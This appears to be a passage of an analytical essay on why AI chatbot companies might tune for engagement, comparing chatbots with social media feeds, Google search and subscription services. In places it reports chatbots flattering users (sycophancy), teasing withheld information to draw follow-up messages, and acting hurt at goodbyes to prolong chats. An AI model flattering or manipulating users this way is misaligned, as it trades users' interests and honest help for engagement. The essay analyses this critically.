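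OpenAI also needed money. By late 2025 investors valued it at $500 billion, and it expected an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028. A company in that position needs more users and subscribers even if no rival is close. From August 2025, the lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to tune less for engagement, just as competition was becoming more intense.

Users also left for reasons unrelated to personality. In February 2026, OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense caused a spike in ChatGPT uninstalls, according to Sensor Tower data in *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time*. In August, Altman said OpenAI had fallen behind because of its product direction and its research on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). If he is right, a more charming chatbot wouldn't have solved OpenAI's main problem.

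### How other companies compare

Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI reach users and earn money in different ways, so comparing them might help separate the effects of competition from those of revenue. But outsiders know much less about these companies' internal decisions than about OpenAI's. Journalists have seen OpenAI's memos and interviewed dozens of its employees, and OpenAI has published its own accounts of what went wrong.

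*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* provides one small comparison. It tested models for teasers and also counted how often each company's models offered to do extra related work.

| Model | Replies tested | Replies offering extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 17% |
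| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 71% |

The rates differ more among OpenAI's own models than between GPT-5.3 Chat and its rivals, although OpenAI's models all have the same owner and competitors. This suggests that details of training matter a good deal. The models also ran without the companies' system prompts, which could change the rates, and an offer of extra work may simply be helpful.

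Google has the strongest distribution of the companies with a popular assistant, and its large advertising business means it can afford to wait for Gemini to make money. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, still reports Gemini's monthly users to investors as a measure of success, and called the Gemini 3 model a "positive driver" of growth. So Google wants people to use Gemini more, but there is no sign in its low numbers in the table that it seeks this through constant follow-up offers.

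Anthropic has no phone or social network to reach people through, and in 2025 it had far fewer consumer users than OpenAI or Google. If competition alone determined how much chatbots flatter users, Anthropic's should have been among the most flattering. Amanda Askell, who leads its work on Claude's behaviour, said in May 2025 that she wanted Claude to be like a good friend, who tells people the truth when they need to hear it and doesn't just try to capture their attention. Three months later, Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, though this happens too rarely to reduce usage much.

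Anthropic's practice has fallen short of its aims. In 2023 its own researchers found sycophancy in its models as well as in OpenAI's and Meta's, and suggested that training on human ratings was partly responsible. Claude's daily users also spent more time with it in January 2026 than any rival's users did, averaging 34.7 minutes, according to the Apptopia data in Nolan. This may be because many of them are programmers and office workers. But since a company without adverts had the highest average, time spent is a poor way to tell which companies are tuning for it.

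Meta can reach people through WhatsApp and Instagram and earns its money from adverts. Its published experiment with hearts as a reward is the clearest demonstration by any large company that a chatbot can win more approval while becoming less helpful. In the same investigation that described ChatGPT's headache remedies, AI characters on Instagram messaged Shroff first. This makes sense if the company profits from her attention and can already reach her inbox, but it is hard to explain as a service to someone with a task to finish.

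Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, presented long use as a success, claiming that its millions of users spent hours a day with its chatbots. It denies the allegations in a lawsuit over a 14-year-old boy who had developed a romantic obsession with one of them. Longer conversations are much of what people want from such a product, so the company's closest rivals and market share would not explain its emphasis on time. Neither Anthropic nor Character.AI had a built-in audience like Meta's or Google's, yet they described success in nearly opposite terms. This suggests that what a company sells matters at least as much as how secure its position is.

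## What social media shows

Social media feeds have become much better at holding people's attention. This history supports the view that lock-in strengthens the pressure to tune for engagement if companies made the feeds that way because no rival could take their users, and the opposite view if they did it because a rival was taking their users. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, there is evidence for both explanations, but the largest known jump in use came after TikTok had begun to take people's time.

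Much of the evidence from social media comes from an antitrust case. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, accused Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard more than six weeks of testimony and ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

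### Facebook before TikTok

Years before TikTok reached the United States in 2018, Facebook was trying to get people to use it more. At a 2026 trial in Los Angeles over addictive design, lawyers showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set goals for increasing the time people spent on the app. He testified that the company had since changed its approach.

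In January 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by how likely they were to start conversations, especially among friends. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company had already cut back on viral videos, a change he said had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. This looks like restraint that a company can show when its position is secure.

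Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 make Facebook's new ranking look less generous. People had been commenting and posting less, and Facebook hoped the ranking would reverse that. Its formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and up to 30 for a substantial comment. Angry posts did well, and employees warned that the formula was rewarding outrage. So Facebook had accepted less time from users in exchange for more of another kind of engagement, which wasn't necessarily better for them.

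It is also unclear how secure Facebook felt. When YouTube went offline for 90 minutes in October 2018, time spent on Facebook rose by 7%. One Facebook executive took this as proof that YouTube was already drawing away Facebook's users, and the episode helped persuade the company to invest billions in video.

Meta's clearest use of its strong position was to show more adverts. The share of posts in Facebook's mobile feed that were adverts tripled between 2014 and 2022. Boasberg thought the adverts had improved enough to make up for the increase, but users still prefer fewer of them. In a Facebook experiment, people who saw no adverts spent 7% more time on the site. Showing more adverts therefore makes a feed slightly less engaging, and a company that is short of users has a reason to show fewer.

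Meta also adjusts the number of adverts for each person, showing more to those it predicts would reduce their use least in response. Boasberg considered this ordinary market power, which most businesses have to some degree, rather than proof of a monopoly. But it shows that a company can treat its most captive users worse without doing the same to newcomers.

### The rush to short video

TikTok's main feed shows short videos, mostly from strangers, that an algorithm picks to match each viewer's interests. As TikTok spread, young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. In 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it.

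Meta responded by copying the format, adding short videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. To measure their effect, it gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld them from a control group. People with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened it just over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. These figures imply that the average visit became about a third longer. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that he could think of no other change that had increased time spent by close to that much.

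Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Reels also carried fewer adverts than the rest of the feed, and TikTok estimated that the shift to them would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Without the threat from TikTok, Meta would have had much less reason to accept these costs. This is the best evidence from social media that a threat can make a company tune harder for engagement.

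Meta also expected to earn the money back. It had introduced Stories, posts that vanish after a day, with almost no adverts and added many later. By 2025 it was already increasing the number of adverts in Reels. Meta was investing in one part of its apps while extracting revenue from another, so its overall market position doesn't reliably predict how it treats users in any one part.

TikTok was one of several causes of the change. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also lists faster and cheaper mobile data, better recommendation algorithms and the spread of smartphones, which 35% of Americans owned in 2011 and 91% in 2024. People's lists of Facebook friends were out of date, and they were posting less in public. An internal Instagram presentation warned that the app was running out of friends' posts to show. Meta would probably have moved towards recommended videos anyway,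 but TikTok proved that they worked and made the change urgent.

### What the ruling found about competition for time

The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram mainly competed with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, because people use all four to keep up with friends. Boasberg found that Facebook and Instagram also compete with TikTok and YouTube. Friends' content now accounts for only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram. Boasberg relied heavily on what people did when an app became unavailable.

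| Event | Change in time on Facebook | Change in time on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| India bans TikTok in 2020, nine months later | Up more than 60% | Up 150% |
| The same period in a weighted average of similar countries | No change | Up about 25% |
| TikTok goes offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025 | Up 10–12% | Up 58–72% |

Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist working for Meta. List tracked how 6,000 people used their phones and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. The paid users cut their use by about two-thirds. Among those who used Instagram less, TikTok's share of the freed time was 2.7 times its previous share of their phone use. The multiple was 2.5 for YouTube and 2.4 for Facebook.

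On this evidence, Judge Boasberg put Meta's market share at around 30%, measured by time spent. Even with YouTube excluded, the FTC's own expert put it at only 54%, which Boasberg considered too low for a monopoly.

The ruling doesn't show that people can easily leave these apps. Boasberg observed that someone with several free apps is unlikely to replace one entirely and more often shifts some of her time. She might keep an Instagram account for 15 years and still decide every evening whether to open TikTok instead. As with stored chatbot conversations, a user can be locked in to an account while companies compete intensely for her next half hour, and they tune their products to win that time.

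The ruling also doesn't settle whether Meta was a monopoly when it changed its ranking in 2018. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the judge decided only whether Meta holds a monopoly now. The FTC has appealed, arguing that he should have considered the market as it was when the agency sued, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In October, the agency was still asking for the case to be reinstated, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

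### Where people went when Meta's apps failed

On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Meta's experts found that TikTok gained the largest share of the extra time people spent on other apps, followed by YouTube. But most of the time people would have spent on Meta's apps may not have gone to a rival.

*User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) reports a study by Valet and Dominik Rehse that tracked app and website use on the devices of about 11,900 Americans and 2,400 people in Spain. For each minute of lost Meta use, Americans spent only about eight more seconds on other social media and messaging services, and people in Spain spent about 14 more.

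Americans' total device use also fell, by 1.3 minutes for every minute less they spent on Meta's apps, apparently because those apps often prompt people to pick up their phones and then open something else. In Spain, it fell by 0.4 minutes. This is evidence against treating attention as fixed, the condition under which Ichihashi and Kim's model gives the least favorable results for competition.

Valet also finds that Americans used YouTube slightly less during the outage, which conflicts with the court's evidence that YouTube use rose. The drop may have occurred because some people reach YouTube through links on Meta's apps, but the two analyses also used different data and methods. Both cover a disruption of only a few hours, which most people could wait out. *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, by the economist Guy Aridor, reports a longer experiment that blocked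 Instagram or YouTube on people's phones for one or two weeks. It also found that people turned to much more than similar apps, including activities away from their phones.

During the outage, people who already used a rival moved about ten times as much of their time to other services as people who used only Meta's. Having tried an alternative before seems to matter a great deal. In the four weeks after the outage, Meta's share of its heaviest users' time kept falling relative to its share of light users' time, and in the United States most of the difference went to TikTok and Snapchat. A few hours away may have weakened a habit or made an alternative more familiar.

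### Use that people would rather avoid

Boasberg treated longer use as evidence that people liked Reels. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. But when Facebook showed some users 20% more of these posts and others 20% fewer, the time they spent on Facebook hardly changed. Boasberg concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want" by moving to recommended videos.

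That conclusion has the weakness Kleinberg and colleagues describe, because time spent doesn't show whether people value something or find it hard to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to separate the two. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested for habit, in which using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, and for poor self-control, which leads people to use an app more than they had planned.

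To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily limits that they usually couldn't override on the spot. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to have this feature for three weeks.

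Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much less people would use the apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems. The estimate was 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, which is larger than the effect of the limits because each day's overuse feeds the next day's habit. That figure depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to costs. The participants were also volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits in the first months of the pandemic.

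Participants varied widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment, so the estimates may be out of date.

Most participants were well aware of the problem. They underestimated their future use by only about 4%, and they correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. This casts doubt on the view that awareness protects users, since someone can know that she will spend more of her evening on an app than she wants and still open it. Rosenquist and colleagues hope that a rival would win such users over with a safer service, and users' willingness to pay for limits suggests some demand for one. But users would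 have to choose the safer service at the moment when the other app tempts them.

People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the economists Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth offered American college students real money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave alone, but would have paid $28 for everyone at her university to leave together, herself included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many users would therefore prefer that the platform didn't exist, even though they would want to be paid to quit on their own.

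Competition may not remove this kind of lock-in. TikTok and Instagram compete hard for students' time, but students can be trapped on both at once, because leaving either one means missing what their friends see there.

*A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over the design of Instagram and YouTube and their failure to warn young users. Four months earlier, Boasberg had found that the two companies were competing fiercely. The findings are compatible because he was deciding whether rivals constrained Meta, while the jurors were deciding whether the products had harmed one young woman. Competition evidently did not prevent a design that a jury considered negligent, though neither case tested whether competition had caused it.

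### What a notification test shows about patience

In a long-running test, Meta's analysts sent some people fewer Facebook notifications. These people used Facebook less at first, since notifications bring people back to the app, but later they used it more than those who received the usual number. People had probably learned to ignore all notifications because too many were unimportant.

A two-week A/B test would have led Facebook to keep sending the alerts. Whether a company profits from waiting for a later gain depends partly on how long its users stay. Suppose that sending fewer notifications reduces use for a year and increases it from then on, and that the company discounts profits by 5% a month. If users have a 98% chance of staying each month, the later monthly gain per remaining user has to be about 1.4 times the early monthly loss for the change to be profitable. If they have an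 80% chance, it has to be 26 times the loss, because few of them will still be there after a year.

This supports the argument that companies which expect to keep their users treat them better. But Facebook still measured success by how much people used the app. Facebook's patience helped users because the alerts annoyed them enough to reduce their use eventually. Patience would not protect them from something that kept use high for years, as Reels or a chatbot's flattery might.

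### Where chatbots differ from feeds

A service has network effects when it becomes more valuable as more people use it. These effects are much weaker for chatbots than for social media, so the collective trap that Bursztyn and his co-authors describe should be rare among chatbot users. Most people in Zou's survey already knew an alternative, and the people who moved during the Meta outage had some experience with a rival.

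Chatbot companies also earn much of their money from subscriptions. Meta offers European users advert-free versions of its apps from €5.99 a month, but fewer than one in 10,000 have subscribed. Its advertising revenue in 2024 was $161 billion, or roughly $50 per Facebook user, about 20 times what ChatGPT's adverts bring in per weekly user. An extra hour on Instagram is therefore worth far more to Meta than an extra hour of free chat is to OpenAI. An extra hour from a subscriber mostly costs OpenAI money. This difference would largely disappear if adverts in chatbots became as profitable as Meta's.

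Finally, many conversations with a chatbot have a natural end. Someone who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet is finished when the spreadsheet works. Instagram could run out of friends' posts to show, but its supply of strangers' videos is endless, so a viewer never reaches a point where she has finished. Companionship and role-play have no natural stopping point either, so short video is a much closer precedent for them.

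## What search engines and subscriptions show

A web search usually takes even less time than asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. If someone looking up a train time spends five minutes on the results page, the search has probably failed. Search is therefore a better precedent than Instagram for chatbots used to answer quick questions. Subscriptions such as Netflix and Amazon Prime are a precedent for paid chatbots.

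Google's search engine also shows how a company behaves when hardly any users leave. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled about 90% of American web searches and about 95% of those on phones.

### Defaults and worse results

Google pays Apple, Samsung, mobile networks and browser makers to make its search engine the default on their products. Mehta found that Google paid $26.3 billion for this in 2021, and that about half of American searches went through the defaults it paid for. He also found that in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, about 80% of searches went to Bing, which few people used elsewhere. Some Edge users may be loyal to Microsoft, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

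Mehta also relied on a 2020 Google study, which indicated that the company would lose no search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. Economists treat the ability to raise prices without losing customers as a sign of monopoly power, and Mehta reasoned that the ability to lower quality without losing them is a similar sign. The study doesn't show that Google used this power, and Mehta accepted that people widely considered its search engine the best.

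Steady revenue also doesn't mean that users wouldn't mind worse results. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug in a Bing experiment that gave people very poor results. Queries per person rose by more than 10%, and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. Google's revenue might have held up partly for the same reason. Kohavi and his colleagues concluded that companies should judge a search engine by how often people come back, and should aim to reduce the number of queries people need each time.

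Ryan Moulton, an engineer who worked on Google's search ranking, disputes the claim that quality barely affects how much people search. In posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025, he said he had measured the effect himself and had worked on a slide showing "enormous user growth" from better ranking. His account is compatible with the 2020 study if better results attract new searches while people who already rely on Google put up with somewhat worse results.

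### Why people stay with Google

People might stay with Google because it is better, because switching is a nuisance, because they underestimate its rivals, or because they never think about switching. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment on American desktop users to separate these reasons. The table shows what they did with different groups of Google users, using figures from an earlier version of the paper.

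| What the researchers did | What it tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Required people to choose a search engine | Whether the effort of switching holds them | Bing's market share rose by 1.1 percentage points |
| Paid people to use Bing for two weeks | Whether they underestimate Bing | They thought better of Bing afterwards, and 33% preferred to keep using it |
| Changed people's default to Bing | Whether they pay attention | Many never changed it back |

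Very few people left Google when they had to choose a search engine, so the effort of changing a setting was not what had kept most of them there. But a third of those who spent two weeks with Bing wanted to stay with it, so many people had been choosing Google partly because they underestimated Bing. In a summary for ProMarket, the researchers say that Google's results are better, but by less than its users believe.

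The 33% may be a little too high as a measure of mistaken beliefs. People who accept money to try Bing are probably more open to it than those who refuse, and two weeks is long enough to form a new habit. Allcott and colleagues use a model based on the experiment to estimate that removing all these obstacles would double Bing's market share, which would still leave Google well ahead.

This kind of lock-in needs no stored history and takes hardly any effort to maintain. Some people who use only Gemini because it came with their phone are probably in the same position. They aren't choosing between chatbots, so a company gains little from charming them or from giving them better answers. Mistaken beliefs may matter less for chatbots than for search, though, because four in five people in Zou's survey had already tried a second assistant.

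### The dispute over query targets

Even with about 90% of the market, Google could miss its revenue forecasts. On 5 February 2019, two managers of its search advertising declared a "code yellow", an internal alert over revenue. One of them, Jerry Dischler, gave three reasons in *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), an email chain that became evidence in the case. Searches were growing much more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers. Google was also releasing revenue-raising changes slightly later than it had the year before, and some advertisers and industries were spending less. The alert would end only when revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the planned changes were on track.

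Google did not normally ask its search engineers to worry about revenue, and Dischler wrote that managers took pride in this. During the alert, however, Google reassigned search and Chrome engineers to find out why query growth had slowed. The alert lasted seven weeks, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*.

Darin Fisher, who worked on Chrome, forwarded the email to Ben Gomes, the head of search. Fisher suspected that Edge and the spread of Windows 10 were a large part of the problem, particularly after people had bought new computers over the holidays. So at least one manager at this dominant company thought it was losing searches to a rival's default.

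In March, Gomes told other executives that the pressure annoyed him, according to Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’*. The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) quotes him as saying that his team was "getting too close to the money" and that he feared "growth is all we are thinking about". He didn't object to wanting more users or queries, but he worried about how Google would get them.

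Near Media's *Is Google's engagement-hacking masking stalled growth?* quotes another email from 2019, in which Gomes wrote that Google could easily raise the number of queries for a while in "user negative ways". It could turn off spelling correction or ranking improvements, or fill the page with refinements (buttons that narrow a search). People who mistyped a word or got poor results would have to search again, and Google could show them more adverts. A chatbot gets a second message from the user in much the same way when it mentions a mistake hairdressers make but doesn't say what the mistake is.

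Google seems to have chosen milder measures. According to Search Engine Journal, Anil Sabharwal, an executive in charge of Chrome, reported that he had approval for two changes to the address bar's suggestions, both of which increased queries. His team also planned to test moving search suggestions towards the top. Such suggestions can save people typing, so more queries don't necessarily mean worse service. Near Media argues that people who wanted to raise engagement had won by 2024, because Google's pages were full of refinements, each leading to a new query and new adverts. That is an outsider's inference from how the pages look, and many people find refinements useful.

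The alert is evidence that a secure company can keep pushing for more use. Fisher's suspicion about Edge suggests that fear of a rival played some part, but Dischler set the targets in terms of revenue, and adverts made each extra search valuable to Google. If Google had charged a flat fee, it would not have had this reason to want people to search twice for the same thing.

### Why Google showed fewer adverts

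Google has also published research that led it to show fewer adverts. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how people learn to ignore adverts ("ads blindness") or to notice them ("ads sightedness"). To measure this learning, the researchers showed one group of users different adverts from those shown to a control group for a long period, then showed both groups the same adverts. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked was due to what people had learned.

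People learned whether to pay attention to adverts mainly from the quality of those they had already seen or clicked on. If those had been irrelevant or had led to poor web pages, people paid less attention to later ones. Google therefore gave quality more weight in the auction that decides which adverts appear. It also halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages, according to the paper *Focus on the Long-Term*.

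Showing fewer adverts can earn more money. Suppose extra adverts raise clicks by 10% at first, but over the following year people learn to click on adverts 12% less often. Clicks then fall to 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.97 of their original level, so the extra adverts lose money, even though a two-week test would have shown a gain of nearly 10%.

This is good evidence that a company can hold back for the sake of users who never leave. Google's users could hurt it by ignoring its adverts, even if they had no intention of trying Bing. Its large market share may even have given it more reason to hold back. If people who learn to ignore adverts on one search engine also ignore them on others, a company with 90% of searches bears most of the loss from showing bad adverts, whereas most of the loss caused by a company with 10% falls on its rivals.

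Still, Google was protecting its revenue, and the code yellow came only four years after the research appeared. Fewer adverts aren't always better for users either. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment in which a search engine made adverts less prominent for some of its 3.3 million American users. How people then used the search engine suggests that they preferred the version with more prominent adverts. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, so the adverts may have led people to sites they would otherwise have missed.

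Music listeners reacted differently, perhaps because an audio advert interrupts what they came for. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided almost 35 million Pandora users into nine groups for 21 months. The group with the most adverts heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Users who heard more adverts listened less, and the long-run effect was about three times as large as a one-month test would have found. Some paid for a subscription without adverts. Like Google, Pandora would have misjudged how many adverts to run if it had relied on short tests.

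OpenAI has a similar reason to be careful with adverts in ChatGPT now that most of its advertisers pay for clicks or other results, not for views. Flattery isn't checked in this way, because a user who has learned to discount ChatGPT's praise doesn't click on fewer adverts as a result, and she may keep asking it questions. OpenAI loses revenue only if she eventually uses ChatGPT less or cancels her plan.

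### Subscriptions that people forget

A subscriber can be profitable without using the product at all. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used bank card replacements to measure how often people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want. When a card expires or is lost, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep her subscription, so that month she has to decide whether to keep it, which she could otherwise put off.

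The researchers used card payments to ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, from 2017 to 2021. Their agreement with the card company prevents them from naming the services. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions held by people whose cards changed 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up.

NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* finds that cancellations jumped for all ten services in the month subscribers got a new payment card. Among people who got a new card after a year, the share still subscribing dropped sharply, then declined along its earlier trend to around 35% after two years. A card change can't make a service worse, so many of those who cancelled had presumably lost interest months before.

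In the researchers' main explanation, most subscribers are simply not paying attention. Each month, a subscriber thinks about whether to keep the service with probability λ, and

chance of cancelling = λ × chance that the service is now worth less to her than its price

When a subscriber's card changes, she has to think about the subscription, so λ is 1. If 2% of subscribers cancelled in an ordinary month and 11% in the month of a new card, λ in an ordinary month would be about 0.18. This is the average estimate across the ten services, but the estimates range from 0.04 to 0.50. The table shows how long, on average, someone would keep paying for a $20 service she had permanently stopped wanting.

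| Monthly chance of paying attention | Extra months she pays | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | $20 |
| 0.18 | 4.6 | $91 |
| 0.04 | 24 | $480 |

Einav and colleagues also consider a second explanation, in which people pay attention every month but find it a nuisance to act. Cancelling normally takes effort, but when the card changes, renewing takes effort instead. If so, some of those who left may still have liked the service slightly, but not enough to type in a card number. The researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but they think inattention matters more, and point to a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions.

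Inertia raises sellers' revenue by an average of 87% if the cause is inattention and 120% if it is switching costs, and for some services it more than triples revenue. These figures assume that inertia doesn't affect who signs up. In a newspaper experiment that the researchers cite, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers anticipate that they will be slow to cancel, though others probably don't. In a 2023 version of the paper, Einav and colleagues found more inattention among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

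### What inertia does to the incentive to be useful

Inertia delays the penalty for a worse product. Suppose a change to a chatbot would make 10 of every 100 subscribers cancel if they all thought about it. With λ at 0.18, fewer than 2 of those 10 would leave in the first month, and about 7 would leave within six months. With λ at 0.04, only about 2 would leave within six months. In either case, a manager who looked at cancellations a few weeks after the change would barely notice the effect. An improvement that works by keeping people who would otherwise have cancelled is rewarded just as slowly.

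Inattention can also determine whether a company wants people to use its product. In an earlier example, a $20 subscriber who never used her chatbot had an 80% chance of renewing each month and brought in $100, compared with $340 from a regular user. If the idle subscriber cancels as soon as she thinks about it, her chance of renewing is 1 − λ. At the average λ of 0.18, that is 82%, so the company would still gain by getting her to chat regularly. At 0.04, it is 96%, and the company does best to leave her alone, because she brings in $500 and costs nothing to serve.

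Contacting such a customer can prompt them to leave. Einav and colleagues cite work by Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, who tested the effect of a phone company advising customers to move to plans that suited them better. Over the next three months, 10% of those who received the advice left, compared with 6% of those who didn't. A company with many forgetful subscribers therefore has good reason not to ask them whether they are getting enough out of the service.

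Inattention weakens the pressure to tune for engagement because the company collects $20 a month even from subscribers who don't ask the chatbot for advice. But the company doesn't use this security to give blunter and better advice, as defenders of lock-in hope it would.

### Making it hard to cancel

Some subscribers remember they are paying and try to cancel. In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video. The agency alleged that Amazon had signed people up without their clear consent and then made it hard for them to leave. Until that spring, cancelling online meant getting through four pages, making at least six clicks, and choosing among fifteen options. Amazon's employees called the process Iliad, after Homer's long poem.

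Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial. Without admitting wrongdoing, it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to make cancelling simple. Prime was popular, and many members used it every week, so even companies with good products can make cancelling hard. This adds revenue from the few customers who want to leave and doesn't make the service worse for everyone else.

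A company that can keep subscribers by making it hard to cancel has less need to make its product engaging, so obstruction can partly replace engagement tuning. The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied come closest to combining the two, since they made it awkward to end a conversation. But an extra page before cancelling affects a subscriber once, whereas a chatbot that acts hurt at every goodbye affects her each time she ends a conversation. ChatGPT's subscribers can cancel in their account settings, and so many do so in their first month that most can probably find the option.

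### Viewing time and renewal

Netflix has cared a great deal about how long people watch, even though a subscriber pays the same for one film a month as for fifty. In 2015, two of its executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, wrote that changes that increased viewing time also tended to improve retention. Netflix therefore tested its recommendations by measuring both viewing time and cancellations. In 2024, it told shareholders that time spent was its best proxy for customer satisfaction.

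Netflix had a reason to use such a proxy, because few subscribers cancel in any month. A test has to be large or long to detect a change in cancellations, while a change in viewing shows up within days. But a company that uses viewing time as a stand-in for satisfaction will also favour features that keep people watching when they would rather stop, such as starting the next episode automatically. Reed Hastings, then Netflix's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company competed with sleep. Netflix showed no adverts at the time, so a flat fee alone evidently doesn't stop a company from trying to increase viewing time.

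Chatbot companies should be less eager than Netflix for extra hours of use, because they pay for the computing behind every reply. Netflix pays for most of a programme before anyone watches it, so another hour of viewing costs it very little. A chatbot company that, like Netflix, treats time as a sign of satisfaction would therefore want subscribers to return often, but not to stay for hours. That restraint will weaken if computing becomes much cheaper.

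### Which chatbot users these markets resemble

Search engine users most resemble casual free chatbot users who take quick questions to one assistant. A chatbot company earns money from these users through adverts, and many of them never compare its answers with a rival's. Google's record suggests that such a company will limit adverts that people learn to ignore, but will also look for ways to get people to ask more questions. Chatbots have more scope for this than search engines because they write the answer themselves and can end it with an invitation to ask more, whereas in search the linked websites do most of the persuading.

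Some chatbot subscribers also forget to cancel, such as people who took out a $20 plan for one project and stopped opening the app. They are probably a minority, because chatbot subscribers cancel much sooner than Netflix or Spotify subscribers do. But those who keep paying may not all want their plan. Egan and colleagues' card data might allow the same test that Einav and colleagues used. If ChatGPT cancellations jumped when subscribers' cards changed, some of the apparent loyalty to ChatGPT would be forgetfulness.

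Subscribers who chat in the evening for company or entertainment are more like Netflix viewers. They use the service often, notice when it gets dull, and have no task to finish that would end the session. Of all paying users, they give a company the most reason to make the next conversation hard to resist, at least until the computing costs more than their renewal is worth.

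## Whether easier switching would reduce engagement tuning

Suppose subscribers could move years of conversations to a rival chatbot in a minute. If companies prolong chats because users can't easily leave, they should then do so less. If companies flatter users because they fear losing them to rivals, they should flatter them more. If engagement tuning results from how companies earn money, or from what users fail to notice, little should change.

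The model of a company's gain predicts a mixture of these. In it, a switching cost raised a user's chance of staying each month from 80% to 98%. If portable histories halved that cost, her chance would be about 93%. The table shows what a company would gain from a month of tuning, with profits discounted by 5% a month. The first two rows ignore any money from extra time.

| Kind of tuning | Gain at 98% | Gain at 93% |
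|---|---|---|
| Flattery that a settled user likes | 14 cents | 27 cents |
| Flattery that attracts someone choosing her first chatbot | $1.81 | $1.10 |
| Padding that annoys a settled user but earns 20 cents from adverts | 6 cents | −7 cents |

In this model, easier switching is a good remedy for tuning that users dislike but an unreliable one for tuning they enjoy. It would make annoying padding unprofitable, but it would nearly double the incentive to flatter settled users. It would also reduce the incentive to flatter newcomers by making them less valuable. If everyone gets the same chatbot, the total incentive to flatter would fall only if newcomers make up more than about 16% of users.

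### What the import tools transfer

Chatbot companies have already made switching easier in order to win each other's users. The Decoder reports that Anthropic introduced memory imports when people were looking to leave ChatGPT over OpenAI's military deal. Google followed with its own tools on 26 March 2026 (Sanglaji, *Make the switch*, 2026) and was still promoting them in November (Google, *ICYMI*, 2026).

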